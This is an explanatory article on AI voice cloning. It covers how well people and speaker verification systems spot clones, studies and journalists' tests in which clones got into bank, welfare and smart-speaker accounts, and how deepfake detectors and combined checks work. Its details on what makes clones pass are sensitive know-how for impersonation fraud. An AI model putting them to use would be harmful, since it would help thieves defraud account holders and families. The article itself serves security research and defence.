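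López-Jareño and colleagues found that knowing a voice barely helped: listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew a Spanish celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't. Their paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to 80% for familiar ones. Preliminary results from Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, show listeners doing worse with the more famous of two voices. In an article for CREST, a British centre for security research, McVean reports that 120 participants recognised as fake 63% of Donald Trump clones and about 73% of clones of Linus Sebastian, a less famous YouTube presenter. The Trump clones may have been better, but one participant decided that a clip was genuine because the speaker sounded like an "idiot", relying on an opinion of Trump rather than on the audio.

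Fewer studies have looked at closer relationships. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Barnekow and others in which listeners correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025), Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and recordings of their own and their friend's voices, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy and competent than the real recordings. Friends rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, and gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more like the real speaker. Friends seem to hear something strangers miss, but the ratings don't show whether they would recognise a clone as fake.

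*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment closest to real fraud. Researchers worked with seven pairs of relatives or friends and placed calls in a cloned familiar voice that appeared to come from a trusted number. The people who answered found the calls highly persuasive. The experiment had few participants and always presented the voice and number together, so it can't show how much of the persuasion came from the voice. The results do suggest that knowing someone well gives weak protection when the phone displays their name.

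### Does practice help?

People have a limited ability to hear that a voice is cloned. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin, using speech generated by older software. Participants spotted 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand raised accuracy by just under 4 percentage points. Comparing a clip with a reference recording also helped, but someone answering an unexpected call seldom has one ready.

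Müller and Choong found a gain of similar size. Players averaged 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, with no further improvement after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 people were still playing at round 50.

Training may change how the brain responds to AI speech before it improves a person's ability to identify it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 people about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Their judgments barely improved, but scalp electrodes recorded new differences between their responses to the two kinds of speech. Longer training might help people use those differences to identify AI speech. For now, a short course is unlikely to make bank staff or grandparents reliable at it.

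### Doubting real speech

Players in Müller and Choong's game called 36% of the real clips fake, up from 27% in a 2021 version of the same game. Players caught almost the same share of fakes in both versions, 72.9% in 2021 and 71.2% in the later one. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more sceptical of everything.

If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught a larger share of the fakes, about 80% according to the d′ formula. They caught a slightly smaller share, so they must also have become worse at telling fakes from real voices, presumably because the fakes improved.

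Some of the extra suspicion may come from the game, because real voices seem less convincing when heard among good fakes. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real recordings to two groups. Listeners who heard them among generic AI voices called 81% of them human, but those who heard them among clones called 62% human. Müller and Choong also drew some of their real speech from newer collections, which may have been harder to judge. Their result is good evidence that people wrongly reject real voices, but weaker evidence that the public trusts recorded speech less than it did in 2021.

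A warning therefore makes people doubt more genuine callers, just as a stricter threshold makes a speaker verification system reject more of them. After Malinka and colleagues revealed the trick, five of the 31 players judged at least one genuine message to be fake. Genuine calls for help are presumably far more common than cloned ones. Suppose parents get 50 real calls for every clone. At the game's error rates, they would doubt 18 of the real callers and still believe the clone about two times in five. Parents would probably be less suspicious than players who know that half the clips are fake, but they would then miss more clones.

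The experiments did not measure what happens when someone disbelieves a relative who really is calling. A daughter who has just had a car accident may be crying, calling from a stranger's phone and asking for money, much like the fake daughter in the call to Sharon Brightwell. Pain and fear may also make her sound unlike herself. If her mother hangs up because the voice seems wrong, the daughter loses time when she most needs help, and her mother may be unable to reach her on another phone.

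## How often do clones pass speaker verification?

Clones from good text-to-speech software pass research systems on most tries. They pass deployed systems less often, but a thief with several tries still has a fair chance. In the largest published test, Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University tried five cloning tools on three open-source systems, and each system accepted 86% to 97% of the clones from the tool that worked best against it. A national bank's app did better, but it still accepted 45% of the clones from one tool. Journalists have also used clones to get into their own accounts at three British banks and an Australian government agency.

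### From a recording to a decision

A speaker verification system stores a voiceprint at enrolment, makes a second one from the caller's speech and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough.

Many systems make their voiceprints with ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network that Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck of Ghent University described in *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020). The software first divides the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, 100 per second of speech, and describes the sound in each frame with 80 numbers. The network's layers then revise these descriptions using neighbouring frames and averages over the whole recording.

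A recording can last two seconds or thirty, but voiceprints must all have the same length to be comparable. The network therefore has to summarise all the frames at once. For each feature c that it tracks, it gives every frame t a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the feature's values h:

μ(c) = sum over all frames of α(t,c) × h(t,c)

It calculates a weighted standard deviation in the same way. Each feature has its own weights, so a feature that reflects how someone pronounces vowels can draw mainly on the frames that contain vowels. A final layer reduces the averages and deviations to 192 numbers.

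The researchers let training determine what those 192 numbers represent. They trained the network to identify the speaker of a two-second clip from among 5,994 people, and required the correct speaker to outscore the others by a margin. They then removed the identification step and used the 192 numbers to compare people who were not in the training data. On a standard test with human voices, the larger version of the network had an EER of 0.87%.

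The usual measure of similarity between voiceprints a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, if one pictures each list of numbers as an arrow:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose a voiceprint had three numbers instead of 192, and a customer's enrolled voiceprint was (2, 3, 6). This voiceprint and the invented ones below all have a length of 7. The threshold is 0.50.

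| Voice on the line | Voiceprint | Calculation | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | (6, 2, 3) | (12 + 6 + 18) / 49 | 0.73 | Accept |
| A stranger | (−6, 3, 2) | (−12 + 9 + 12) / 49 | 0.18 | Reject |
| A clone of the customer | (6, 3, 2) | (12 + 9 + 12) / 49 | 0.67 | Accept |

A threshold of 0.70 would stop this clone, but it would also reject the customer on a day when a cold or a bad line lowered their score to 0.65. Real scores for clones and genuine speakers are about as close together. Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two recordings of the same person, and their three sets of clones had average scores between 0.56 and 0.68.

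Loosening the threshold can raise the pass rate for clones by many more percentage points than the rate for human impostors. In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026), researchers adjusted the voice settings of a text-to-speech model until its output resembled particular speakers. With the verification system set at its equal error rate (EER) point, 1% of human impostors and 51.7% of the synthetic voices passed. At a looser threshold that let in 5% of human impostors, 89.1% of the synthetic voices passed. If a bank loosened its threshold to spare customers a second try and tested the change only on human impostors, it would miss the larger increase in accepted clones.

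### Why a clone passes

Speaker verification systems are designed to tell people apart. One such model, ECAPA-TDNN, was trained on human voices, so its training did not reward detecting synthetic speech.

The training may even have made the network less sensitive to signs of cloning. Desplanques and colleagues added copies of each recording altered with background noise, echo, a faster or slower tempo, or audio compression, so that the voiceprint would stay much the same under such changes. This helps the network recognize a customer who calls from a train. But a clone can have similar faults, such as odd timing or traces of a codec, and training that keeps these faults from changing a customer's voiceprint probably does the same for a clone's.

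Developers design cloning models to reproduce the same features of a voice that speaker verification measures. They commonly grade clones with speaker verification software. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026), for example, uses a version of ECAPA-TDNN. Some developers also train their models on such grades through reinforcement learning. The model generates several versions of a sentence, software scores them, and training makes versions like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores in *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) include the similarity between the clone's voiceprint and the real speaker's.

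This kind of training is probably not the main reason that clones pass, since a similar reward raised the average score of Zyphra's clones only slightly. A model that can convincingly continue a person's speech has to reproduce the features that make that person recognisable, and a good voiceprint captures largely the same features.

Clones can match the reference clip better than another real recording of the speaker does. Zyphra found this on clean, read speech, and Xiang and colleagues list benchmark results that show the same pattern. In those results, real English recordings had an average similarity score of 0.734, and clones from the Seed-TTS model averaged 0.762. The Chinese figures were 0.755 and 0.796.

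Benchmark scores like these probably overstate how well clones would do against a bank's check, because they compare a clone with the clip that the software copied. A bank compares it with an enrolment recording that the thief has never heard. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.766 on ECAPA-TDNN, near the top of the range that Hong and colleagues give for genuine speakers. According to the paper, its model also copies the reference recording's "acoustic quirks". Copying the sound of a room and a microphone would help less against an enrolment that the customer made on another phone in another room.

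### The Zhejiang University study

To find out how often clones pass, researchers have to run the whole process of enrolment, cloning and decision. Wang and colleagues did this for 7,200 speakers in a study presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They cloned each voice from a single utterance of under 15 seconds, produced 469,844 clones and made more than 1.3 million attempts to pass verification. The recordings of all but 18 speakers came from public collections.

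The team used five cloning tools as supplied, without adjusting them for each victim. XTTS, ElevenLabs and VALL-E X are text-to-speech programs, and FreeVC and DDDM-VC do voice conversion. The targets included three open-source systems, a commercial service from the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK, the voice login of the messaging app WeChat, and the bank's app. Thirty human listeners also judged whether a clone and a genuine recording came from the same speaker.

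| Target | XTTS | ElevenLabs | VALL-E X | FreeVC | DDDM-VC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 91.4% | 86.5% | 80.9% | 11.2% | 32.8% |
| ResNet | 96.6% | 87.2% | 79.9% | 11.8% | 38.5% |
| Resemblyzer | 76.9% | 74.2% | 86.4% | 3.9% | 50.0% |
| iFLYTEK | 77.2% | 81.1% | 67.9% | 27.2% | 42.0% |
| WeChat | 30.0% | not tested | 24.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Bank app | 45.4% | not tested | 31.5% | not tested | not tested |
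| Human listeners | 61.5% | 67.0% | 56.2% | 56.7% | 43.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. For each of the first four systems, the most effective tool got into the accounts of 97% to 99% of victims within ten tries.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the open-source systems rejected the real speakers, so lenient thresholds may explain part of the high pass rates, but they can't explain all of it. Hong and colleagues set a strict threshold, and 43% to 83% of their clones still passed, though they had trained the cloning software on 20 minutes of speech per person.

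Clones made with text-to-speech passed software checks far more often than those made with voice conversion. Listeners accepted 57% of the clones from FreeVC, a voice conversion system, while the verification software ECAPA-TDNN accepted 11%. With XTTS, a text-to-speech system, listeners were harder to fool than the software. Software and listeners evidently rely on different cues, so a clone that sounds wrong to a bank clerk may still pass the automatic check, and vice versa. The listeners were 18 to 30 years old and knew that some voices were clones, which probably made them more careful than someone answering an ordinary call.

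Clones passed far more often when the stolen recording was clear. When the researchers added noise as loud as the speech, 3.6% of clones passed. When the noise was 30 decibels quieter than the speech, about the level of a quiet office, 80% passed. The recording's length mattered less, with clones passing 65% of the time with five seconds of audio and 80% with 15 seconds. Noise may offer less protection now, because Xiang and colleagues trained their 2026 model to recover a clean voice from noisy, echoing or phone-quality recordings.

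Men and women were about equally easy to impersonate, and success rates varied by less than six percentage points between age groups. Accent had a larger effect, but its direction differed between systems. ECAPA-TDNN accepted 59% of XTTS clones of 31 Nigerian English speakers and 92% of XTTS clones of 120 British and Irish speakers. iFLYTEK's system accepted 95% of clones of the Nigerian speakers and 70% of clones of the British and Irish speakers.

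Smart speakers were the easiest targets. XTTS clones of the 18 volunteers passed every test on Alibaba's Tmall Genie, including placing and paying for an order. An Amazon Echo always recognised the clones as the victim and disclosed private information, and the clones completed a purchase 83% of the time.

### One try or three

The bank test matters most for fraud, but it was a small one. The 18 people whose voices the researchers enrolled were Chinese students in their twenties and thirties. For each person and each of two tools, the researchers made three clones from a recorded paragraph and three from recited digits. The app accepted 45.37% of the XTTS clones, or 49 of 108. It allows few failed logins, so the researchers also worked out how often at least one clone in a set of three would get through, and the answer was 69.45%. (The paper's introduction gives 45.37% as the share of victims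 compromised, but the results table shows that it is the share of clones.)

If every try had the same 45.37% chance, whoever the victim was and whatever happened on the other tries, three tries would succeed more often than that:

1 − (1 − 0.4537)³ = 1 − 0.163 = 0.837, or about 84%

The same calculation for the other combinations gives these results.

| Service and tool | One clone passes | Tries | Expected if tries were independent | Victims compromised |
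|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank app, XTTS | 45.37% | 3 | 84% | 69.45% |
| Bank app, VALL-E X | 31.48% | 3 | 68% | 66.67% |
| WeChat, XTTS | 30.00% | 10 | 97% | 57.36% |
| WeChat, VALL-E X | 24.17% | 10 | 94% | 80.56% |

Attempts against the same person tend to succeed or fail together, because the clones share a cloning tool, a reference recording and an enrolled voiceprint. If XTTS copies somebody badly, the second and third clones will probably fail like the first. Suppose clones pass 75% of the time for half the customers and 15% for the other half. The average is 45%, close to the bank's figure. Three tries then succeed against 98% of the first group and 39% of the second, or about 69% overall, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Real customers won't fall into two such distinct groups, but any variation in pass rates between them lowers the overall result below 84%.

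Chance may account for some of the gap. The 69.45% comes from 36 sets of three clones, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if the sets are independent. The real margin is probably wider because the sets came from only 18 people. The WeChat results are stronger evidence that successes cluster by person. Every WeChat clone of a given person read the same eight digits, so ten tries were more like one try repeated than ten separate tries. XTTS clones had the higher success rate on WeChat, but VALL-E X clones got into many more accounts because their successes were spread over more people.

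A limit of three tries therefore protects some customers well and others hardly at all, and customers can't easily tell which group they are in. A thief who fails can also switch to another tool or recording, which makes the next tries less like the earlier ones.

The test favoured the attackers in some ways. The researchers had clean recordings and assembled the enrolment samples from digits the volunteers read in a ten-minute session, so the enrolment samples and the recordings used for cloning probably came from the same microphone. However, the clones had to work when played aloud through a phone. The researchers completed a transfer and a cash machine withdrawal, but they did not attack the bank's other security checks, which a real thief would also have to pass. The bank acknowledged the weakness and asked for a six-month delay before publication, so its app may have changed since.

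### Fixed phrases and fresh digits

The phrase a system asks people to say matters less against a clone than against a recording. WeChat has users repeat the same eight digits at every login. The bank chooses new ones each time, but it accepted a larger share of clones than WeChat did. The two companies use different software and probably different thresholds, so this doesn't show that new digits make a system weaker.

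On WeChat, clones made from recordings of the victim speaking digits passed more often than clones made from recordings of ordinary text. The pass rates were 36% and 24% for XTTS, and 32% and 17% for VALL-E X. An attacker could get a recording of spoken digits from a video in which the victim reads a phone number aloud.

Many telephone services use the same fixed phrase for all their customers, so a thief can prepare the cloned phrase before calling. Journalists have tested several on their own accounts. In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice* (2023), Joseph Cox describes recording five minutes of his speech and cloning his voice with a free ElevenLabs service. He called Lloyds Bank, typed in his date of birth and played the clone saying "my voice is my password". Several attempts failed, but the bank let him in after he had the software read a longer text,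 which made the rhythm more natural. He could then see his balances and recent transfers.

A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist used four minutes of audio to get into his account at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency. According to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*, a caller also needs the customer's reference number, which Centrelink prints on its letters. About 3.8 million people had used the agency's voice check by then. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that the journalist did not say how many attempts he made.

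In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the BBC's Shari Vahl describes testing a cloned voice on Santander and Halifax in 2024. An expert made the clone from a radio interview, and both banks accepted it when she played it over studio loudspeakers. It worked again when she repeated the test at home with an iPad speaker.

These tests prove that a clone can pass, but they can't show how often. There were only a few, the journalists used their own personal details, and a failed test would have been less newsworthy. The tests also covered fewer systems than the list of names suggests. Halifax belongs to Lloyds Banking Group, which introduced one system for both banks, according to Biometric Update's *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance voice biometrics*. Nuance, a speech technology company owned by Microsoft, supplied that system and Centrelink's.

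Centrelink still relies on a fixed phrase. Customers enrol by repeating "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, and say it again on later calls, according to Services Australia's page *Create your voiceprint* (updated November 2026). The agency also says the system can tell when a caller is an impostor or is playing a recording.

### Checks during a conversation

Some call centres use passive verification, in which software makes a voiceprint from whatever the customer says while explaining the problem to an employee. The customer doesn't have to remember a set phrase, and the check can continue throughout the call.

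Neither the journalists nor Wang and colleagues tested a live service of this type. The closest evidence comes from the open-source systems and iFLYTEK, which enrolled people with about 30 seconds of arbitrary speech and then checked clones saying unrelated sentences. Text-to-speech clones passed 68% to 97% of the time, so letting people speak freely does little by itself to stop clones.

A thief's practical difficulty is keeping up the conversation. Voice conversion suits that best, but it was the weaker method in the Zhejiang tests, passing between 4% and 50% of the time. The systems tested, FreeVC and DDDM-VC, are older than the low-delay systems published in 2025 and 2026, which may pass more often. A thief could also play a prepared sentence or two and then claim that the line is poor.

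### The vendors' reply

Companies that sell voice checks reply that these experiments tested only part of their products. Nuance conceded that a voice biometric engine "on its own may be vulnerable" to synthetic speech, and advised customers to avoid any product without a proven detector. Its own product, Gatekeeper, includes a detector, for which Beranek (2023), a Nuance vice-president, claimed a detection rate of 99% in *How Gatekeeper biometric authentication detects and beats synthetic voices*.

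The 99% rate does not apply to a caller who says only a passphrase. Nuance said in another post that its detection algorithm catches 86% of synthetic speech, and that the rate reaches 99% when the product also analyses a person's habits of language. Five or six fixed words don't reveal those habits. At 86%, about one clone in seven would get past the detector, though it would still have to match the voiceprint. The company's figures also mean little unless we know what share of genuine customers the detector wrongly flags.

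The Centrelink test took place a month after Beranek's post. Services Australia said at the time that its system could recognise recordings and impostors. The published accounts don't show whether its safeguards missed the clone or the newer detector was not yet in use there.

The vendors' argument about call data is stronger. A bank can check the caller's number, location and request, and demand further proof if something is unusual. The journalists were testing their own accounts, so these checks had nothing unusual to detect. Santander's automated line told Vahl that it had recognised her registered phone number before it asked for her voice, and she acknowledges that a thief would have needed her phone, unlocked. Biometric Update similarly says that location data might catch many frauds, but not one that the account's owner carries out. The tests therefore measure the voice check fairly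 well but overstate how easily a stranger could get into an account.

A caller who passes verification with a cloned voice may do harm without moving any money. Vahl had recently interviewed a woman who trusted a fraudster posing as her bank because he knew her recent transactions. Cox could see a list of transactions at Lloyds after his clone spoke the passphrase. Lloyds and Santander both said they knew of no fraud committed this way against their customers, but neither explained how it would detect a thief who used a clone only to gather information.

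## Can software detect synthetic speech?

Software can detect most fully synthetic recordings, and in recent tests the best detectors do it far better than people. Several commercial detectors misclassify about 1% of clips or fewer. Detectors do much worse when someone plays the clone through a loudspeaker, changes only a few words of a real recording or posts the clip on social media. Those trained on only a few speech generators can fail on about a quarter of clips from newer ones. On a phone line, even a 1% error rate can produce far more false alarms than caught clones, because nearly all callers are genuine.

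These detectors rely on accidental traces of synthesis in the sound, whereas watermark software searches for a signal that the generator added on purpose.

### How a detector works

Most current detectors have two parts. A large neural network turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a much smaller classifier turns those numbers into a score.

The large network is usually a self-supervised speech model, which learns from unlabeled recordings. XLS-R, a common choice, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. Its developers hid short stretches of each recording and trained the network to pick the right content for each gap from a set of alternatives. To do this, the network must represent in fine detail how speech normally changes from one moment to the next. These representations also seem to capture many of the faults that speech generators leave behind, although the training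 had nothing to do with fakes.

Researchers often attach a classifier called AASIST to XLS-R. AASIST represents the recording as a network of points, some for moments in time and others for frequency ranges. For each point, it calculates how much weight to give every other point, then combines their information. A slight oddity in the high frequencies can therefore count for more if something else is wrong at the same moment. The last layer produces a score for the whole clip.

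Developers then train the detector on clips labelled human or synthetic. In *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a proprietary detector, the output p is the probability that a clip is synthetic, and training tries to minimise this penalty:

penalty = −log(p) for a synthetic clip, or −log(1 − p) for a human one

If a clip is synthetic, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30, so training punishes confident mistakes most.

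A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the speech model it uses. Lin and colleagues trained several detectors on the same data and measured their equal error rates (EERs) across 14 test sets. AASIST on its own had an EER of 15.7%. A detector built on a mid-sized XLS-R had an EER of 6.1%, and one built on a newer model, w2v-BERT 2.0, had an EER of 1.5%. *DeepFense*, a framework for comparing detectors, also found that the speech model mattered most and that the classifier made little difference.

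### Combining the detector with speaker verification

A detector estimates whether speech is synthetic but doesn't identify the speaker. A thief who speaks in his own voice will pass as human, so a bank also needs speaker verification and has to combine the detection and verification scores into one decision.

The simplest arrangement is a cascade. In *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a detector made from XLS-R and AASIST in front of three speaker verification networks. The system accepts a caller only if the detector classes the speech as human and the voice matches the enrolled one. Each stage can also reject real customers. If the detector rejects 1% of them and verification 3%, about 4% will fail at least one check.

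A second method multiplies the scores. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026), both checks use the same large speech model, which saves memory, and the final score is

combined score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) × probability that the speech is human

where s is the similarity between the two voiceprints. The table applies this to the invented callers from the speaker verification example, with invented detector outputs and a threshold of 0.60.

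| Caller | Similarity | Rescaled | Probability human | Combined | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.64 | Accept |
| A stranger | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.52 | Reject |
| A clone | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Reject |
| A clone that the detector misses | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.63 | Accept |
| The customer on a bad line | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 | Reject |

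The detector does nearly all the work of stopping the clone, since the clone's voiceprint is almost as good as the customer's.

The two scores must be on comparable scales before being combined. *SASV 2022* (2022), the report of a competition for combined systems, gives an equal error rate of 19.31% for one reference system and 1.71% for a version that first put the scores on a common scale.

A single combined score also hides the reason for a rejection. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, trained one network to separate three cases: the customer, another human and synthetic speech. They then calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recording is if the caller is the customer than if the caller is an impostor of either kind:

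likelihood ratio = P(recording | customer) / [w × P(recording | other human) + (1 − w) × P(recording | synthetic)]

Here w is the expected share of impostors who use their own voices. If a bank starts to receive more cloned voices, it can lower w without retraining the network. It can also see which kind of impostor led to a rejection. The method roughly halved the error score on one test collection, SpoofCeleb, but did slightly worse than existing methods on another, ASVspoof 5.

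General-purpose audio language models, which can answer questions about a recording in words, need special training for this task. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, found that without it, two of these models chose the right one of the three cases only 28% and 44% of the time. With special training, the best version reached 89%, compared with 87% for the best conventional system they tested. Training the models to explain their decisions did not consistently improve them.

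### An error rate that rose thirtyfold

Hong and colleagues tested both parts of such a system, and their detector was much less reliable than it first seemed. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three programs. At the strict threshold mentioned earlier, their speaker verification system accepted 82.7% of clones from Bert-VITS2 and 56.2% from GPT-SoVITS, both text-to-speech programs, and 43.1% from RVC, a voice conversion program.

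They then trained detectors on 30 of the speakers and tested them on ten others. XLS-R with AASIST had an EER of 0.83%, AASIST alone had 1.37%, and an older design using hand-picked sound features had 12.43%. All the test clips came from the same three cloning programs as the training clips, so these results don't show how well the detectors would work on clips from other programs.

When Hong and colleagues added speech from eight newer text-to-speech systems, the equal error rate (EER) of their best detector rose to 24.84%. At that rate, the detector misclassified about 39 of the 157 real clips and 42 of the 169 synthetic ones. Because the test was small, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, but even at the low end, the error rate would be about 20 times higher than before.

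Unfamiliar speech doesn't always cause such a large increase in errors. The same detector, trained only on Mandarin, had EERs of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from 2021, which also included speech from generators new to it. Hong and colleagues attribute the larger increase to the design of the newer systems. Some use diffusion, which builds speech by gradually removing noise from a random signal, and they reproduce breathing and natural rhythm better than the programs in the training data. The clips may also have differed in other ways, since most came from systems that were commercial or available only as demonstrations.

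### Much lower error rates elsewhere

Other tests seem to contradict this result. In the ASVspoof competitions, organisers supply training recordings and teams try to detect fakes made by generators not used in those recordings. The best entry in the 2021 deepfake contest had an EER of 15.64%, according to *ASVspoof 2021* (2021). The next edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), replaced studio recordings of about 100 people with home-made audiobooks read by thousands. The organisers asked contributors to tune their fakes against both speaker verification systems and detectors, and passed many clips through phone and internet compression.

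AASIST, a detector that had done well in earlier editions of this test, had an equal error rate (EER) of 29.12%. The best team restricted to the supplied training data had an EER of 8.61%, and the best team allowed to use outside data and pretrained speech models had 2.59%. Error rates on this test have since fallen much further.

| Detector | Source of the result | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
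| AASIST, 2024 | Organisers' baseline | 29.12% |
| Best entry with supplied data only, 2024 | Competition | 8.61% |
| Reality Defender, 2024 | Vendor's competition paper | 5.5% |
| Best entry with outside data, 2024 | Competition | 2.59% |
| Teffic-Audio, 2026 | Developers' report | 1.41% |
| Hiya, 2026 | Speech DF Arena | 0.79% |
| Whispeak V2, 2026 | Speech DF Arena | 0.71% |
| Resemble AI, 2026 | Speech DF Arena | 0.45% |
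| Modulate, 2026 | Speech DF Arena | 0.38% |
| Neural Defend, 2026 | Vendor's own test | 0.14% |

The lowest figure comes from *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work for the company that sells the detector. They ran all 680,774 test recordings through their commercial service, which made 521 errors. They caution that the vendors' figures may not be exactly comparable, because the arena doesn't document which ASVspoof 5 recordings it uses.

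Speech DF Arena is a public leaderboard that scores detectors on 14 collections of real and fake speech. When Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Speech DF Arena*, the best open-source detector had an average equal error rate (EER) of 13.84%. By August 2026, a detector from the vendor Modulate led with an average of 1.104% (Modulate, 2026).

An average EER makes a detector look slightly better than it is, because it assumes the ideal threshold for each of the 14 collections. The arena therefore ranks systems by pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all of them. The two measures can differ greatly. Speech DF Arena (2025) revised the French vendor Whispeak's pooled EER from 3.00% to 8.06%, while its average moved only from 3.05% to 3.17%. The leaders of 2026 do well on both measures. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, Modulate's pooled EER was 1.586% and Teffic-Audio's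 was 1.454%.

Companies can study the arena's public test collections. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* partly addresses this by keeping its answers private. It has 4,524 English clips, half real and half made with modern commercial cloning services. In an early round with 16 detectors, Resemble AI led with 98.05% accuracy, and four commercial products were above 95%. But Reality Defender flagged as fake 53.7% of the real voices it scored, and Corsound AI missed 23.1% of the fakes. Nine open-source detectors scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

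Podonos later reported that an open model had passed 95%, and 13 of the 28 systems in its latest round did so. Neural Defend led with 99.93%, or about three errors in the whole test. Podonos sells evaluations of voice software and has worked with Resemble AI, so it isn't fully independent of the industry it ranks, but it scores every company by the same method.

### Training data and familiar tests

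Differences in training data probably explain most of the conflict between these results. Hong and colleagues trained their detector on output from three cloning programs. Lin and colleagues used 14 collections of fakes, one of which covers 58 generators, and added nearly two million recordings of real speech. A new generator is more likely to resemble one the detector has already learned from when the training data covers so many.

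Experiments that change a detector's training data but keep its design fixed support this explanation. When Lin and colleagues retrained AASIST on their own data, its pooled EER on the arena fell from 32.8% to 15.7%. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a similar comparison on ML-ITW, a collection of clips from social media. XLS-R with AASIST had an EER of 49.4% on those clips, no better than guessing, after training on fakes from 2019. Its EER fell to 27.7% when it was trained on SpoofCeleb, which is newer and more varied.

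Dowerah and colleagues used published versions of almost all the open-source detectors rather than training their own. Nearly all of these versions had been trained on a single dataset from 2019. The early gap between open and commercial detectors on the arena was therefore partly due to the open detectors' older training data.

Training on more data can also improve a detector's test results in ways that won't help on a real call. Lin and colleagues acknowledge training on the official training portions of some of the arena's collections. This is allowed, and the test portions contain different clips and often different generators. But recordings from one collection tend to share microphones, speakers and processing, and a detector can learn those features too. Teffic-Audio had an EER of zero on DFADD and LibriSeVoc, two collections that supplied training data.

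Few vendors say exactly what they trained on, so outsiders can't tell how closely each test resembled the training data. Neural Defend says it did no fine-tuning for any particular benchmark. Its Podonos result is better evidence that it hasn't simply learned the public tests, because Podonos withholds the labels. But Podonos publishes the audio, so a company could label the clips itself. It could also learn something by submitting several times.

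Some detectors have succeeded by using cues other than speech. In older ASVspoof tests, the silences in real and fake clips differed, so a detector could do well by examining them. For this reason, *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses test sets with the non-speech parts removed. The ASVspoof 5 organisers cut the silence from the start and end of every test clip.

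Tests can also include too little variety of real speech. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) argue that a single EER over many generators can hide failures on particular kinds of human speech. For example, in a test with eight languages, Neural Defend's detector wrongly flagged 22.3% of real Polish recordings but at most 4.4% of those in any other language. *DeepFense* also reports that accurate detectors can be strongly biased by language, audio quality and the speaker's gender. A bank with Polish customers would need to test a detector on real Polish speech before using it to turn anyone away.

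### Noise and compression

Detectors identify synthetic speech by small faults in the sound, but noise or compression can hide those faults or create similar ones in real speech. Background noise 10 decibels quieter than the voice raised the equal error rate (EER) of Hong and colleagues' best detector from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training the detector on clips with artificial noise and distortion reduced the rate to 2.55%. Dowerah and colleagues found that adding echo to ASVspoof 5 recordings raised the EERs of three leading open-source detectors by about half.

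Training on damaged audio had an even larger effect on Teffic-Audio. Without it, the detector had an EER of 13.6% on ASVspoof 5. Training with the type of damage Hong and colleagues had used raised the EER to 17.8%. Lin and colleagues then tried a much wider range, including room echo, background music, lost internet packets and nine kinds of compression, and the EER fell to 1.4%. Part of the improvement comes from training on several compression methods that also appear in the test. But phones and messaging apps use these methods too, so the improvement should carry over to many ordinary calls.

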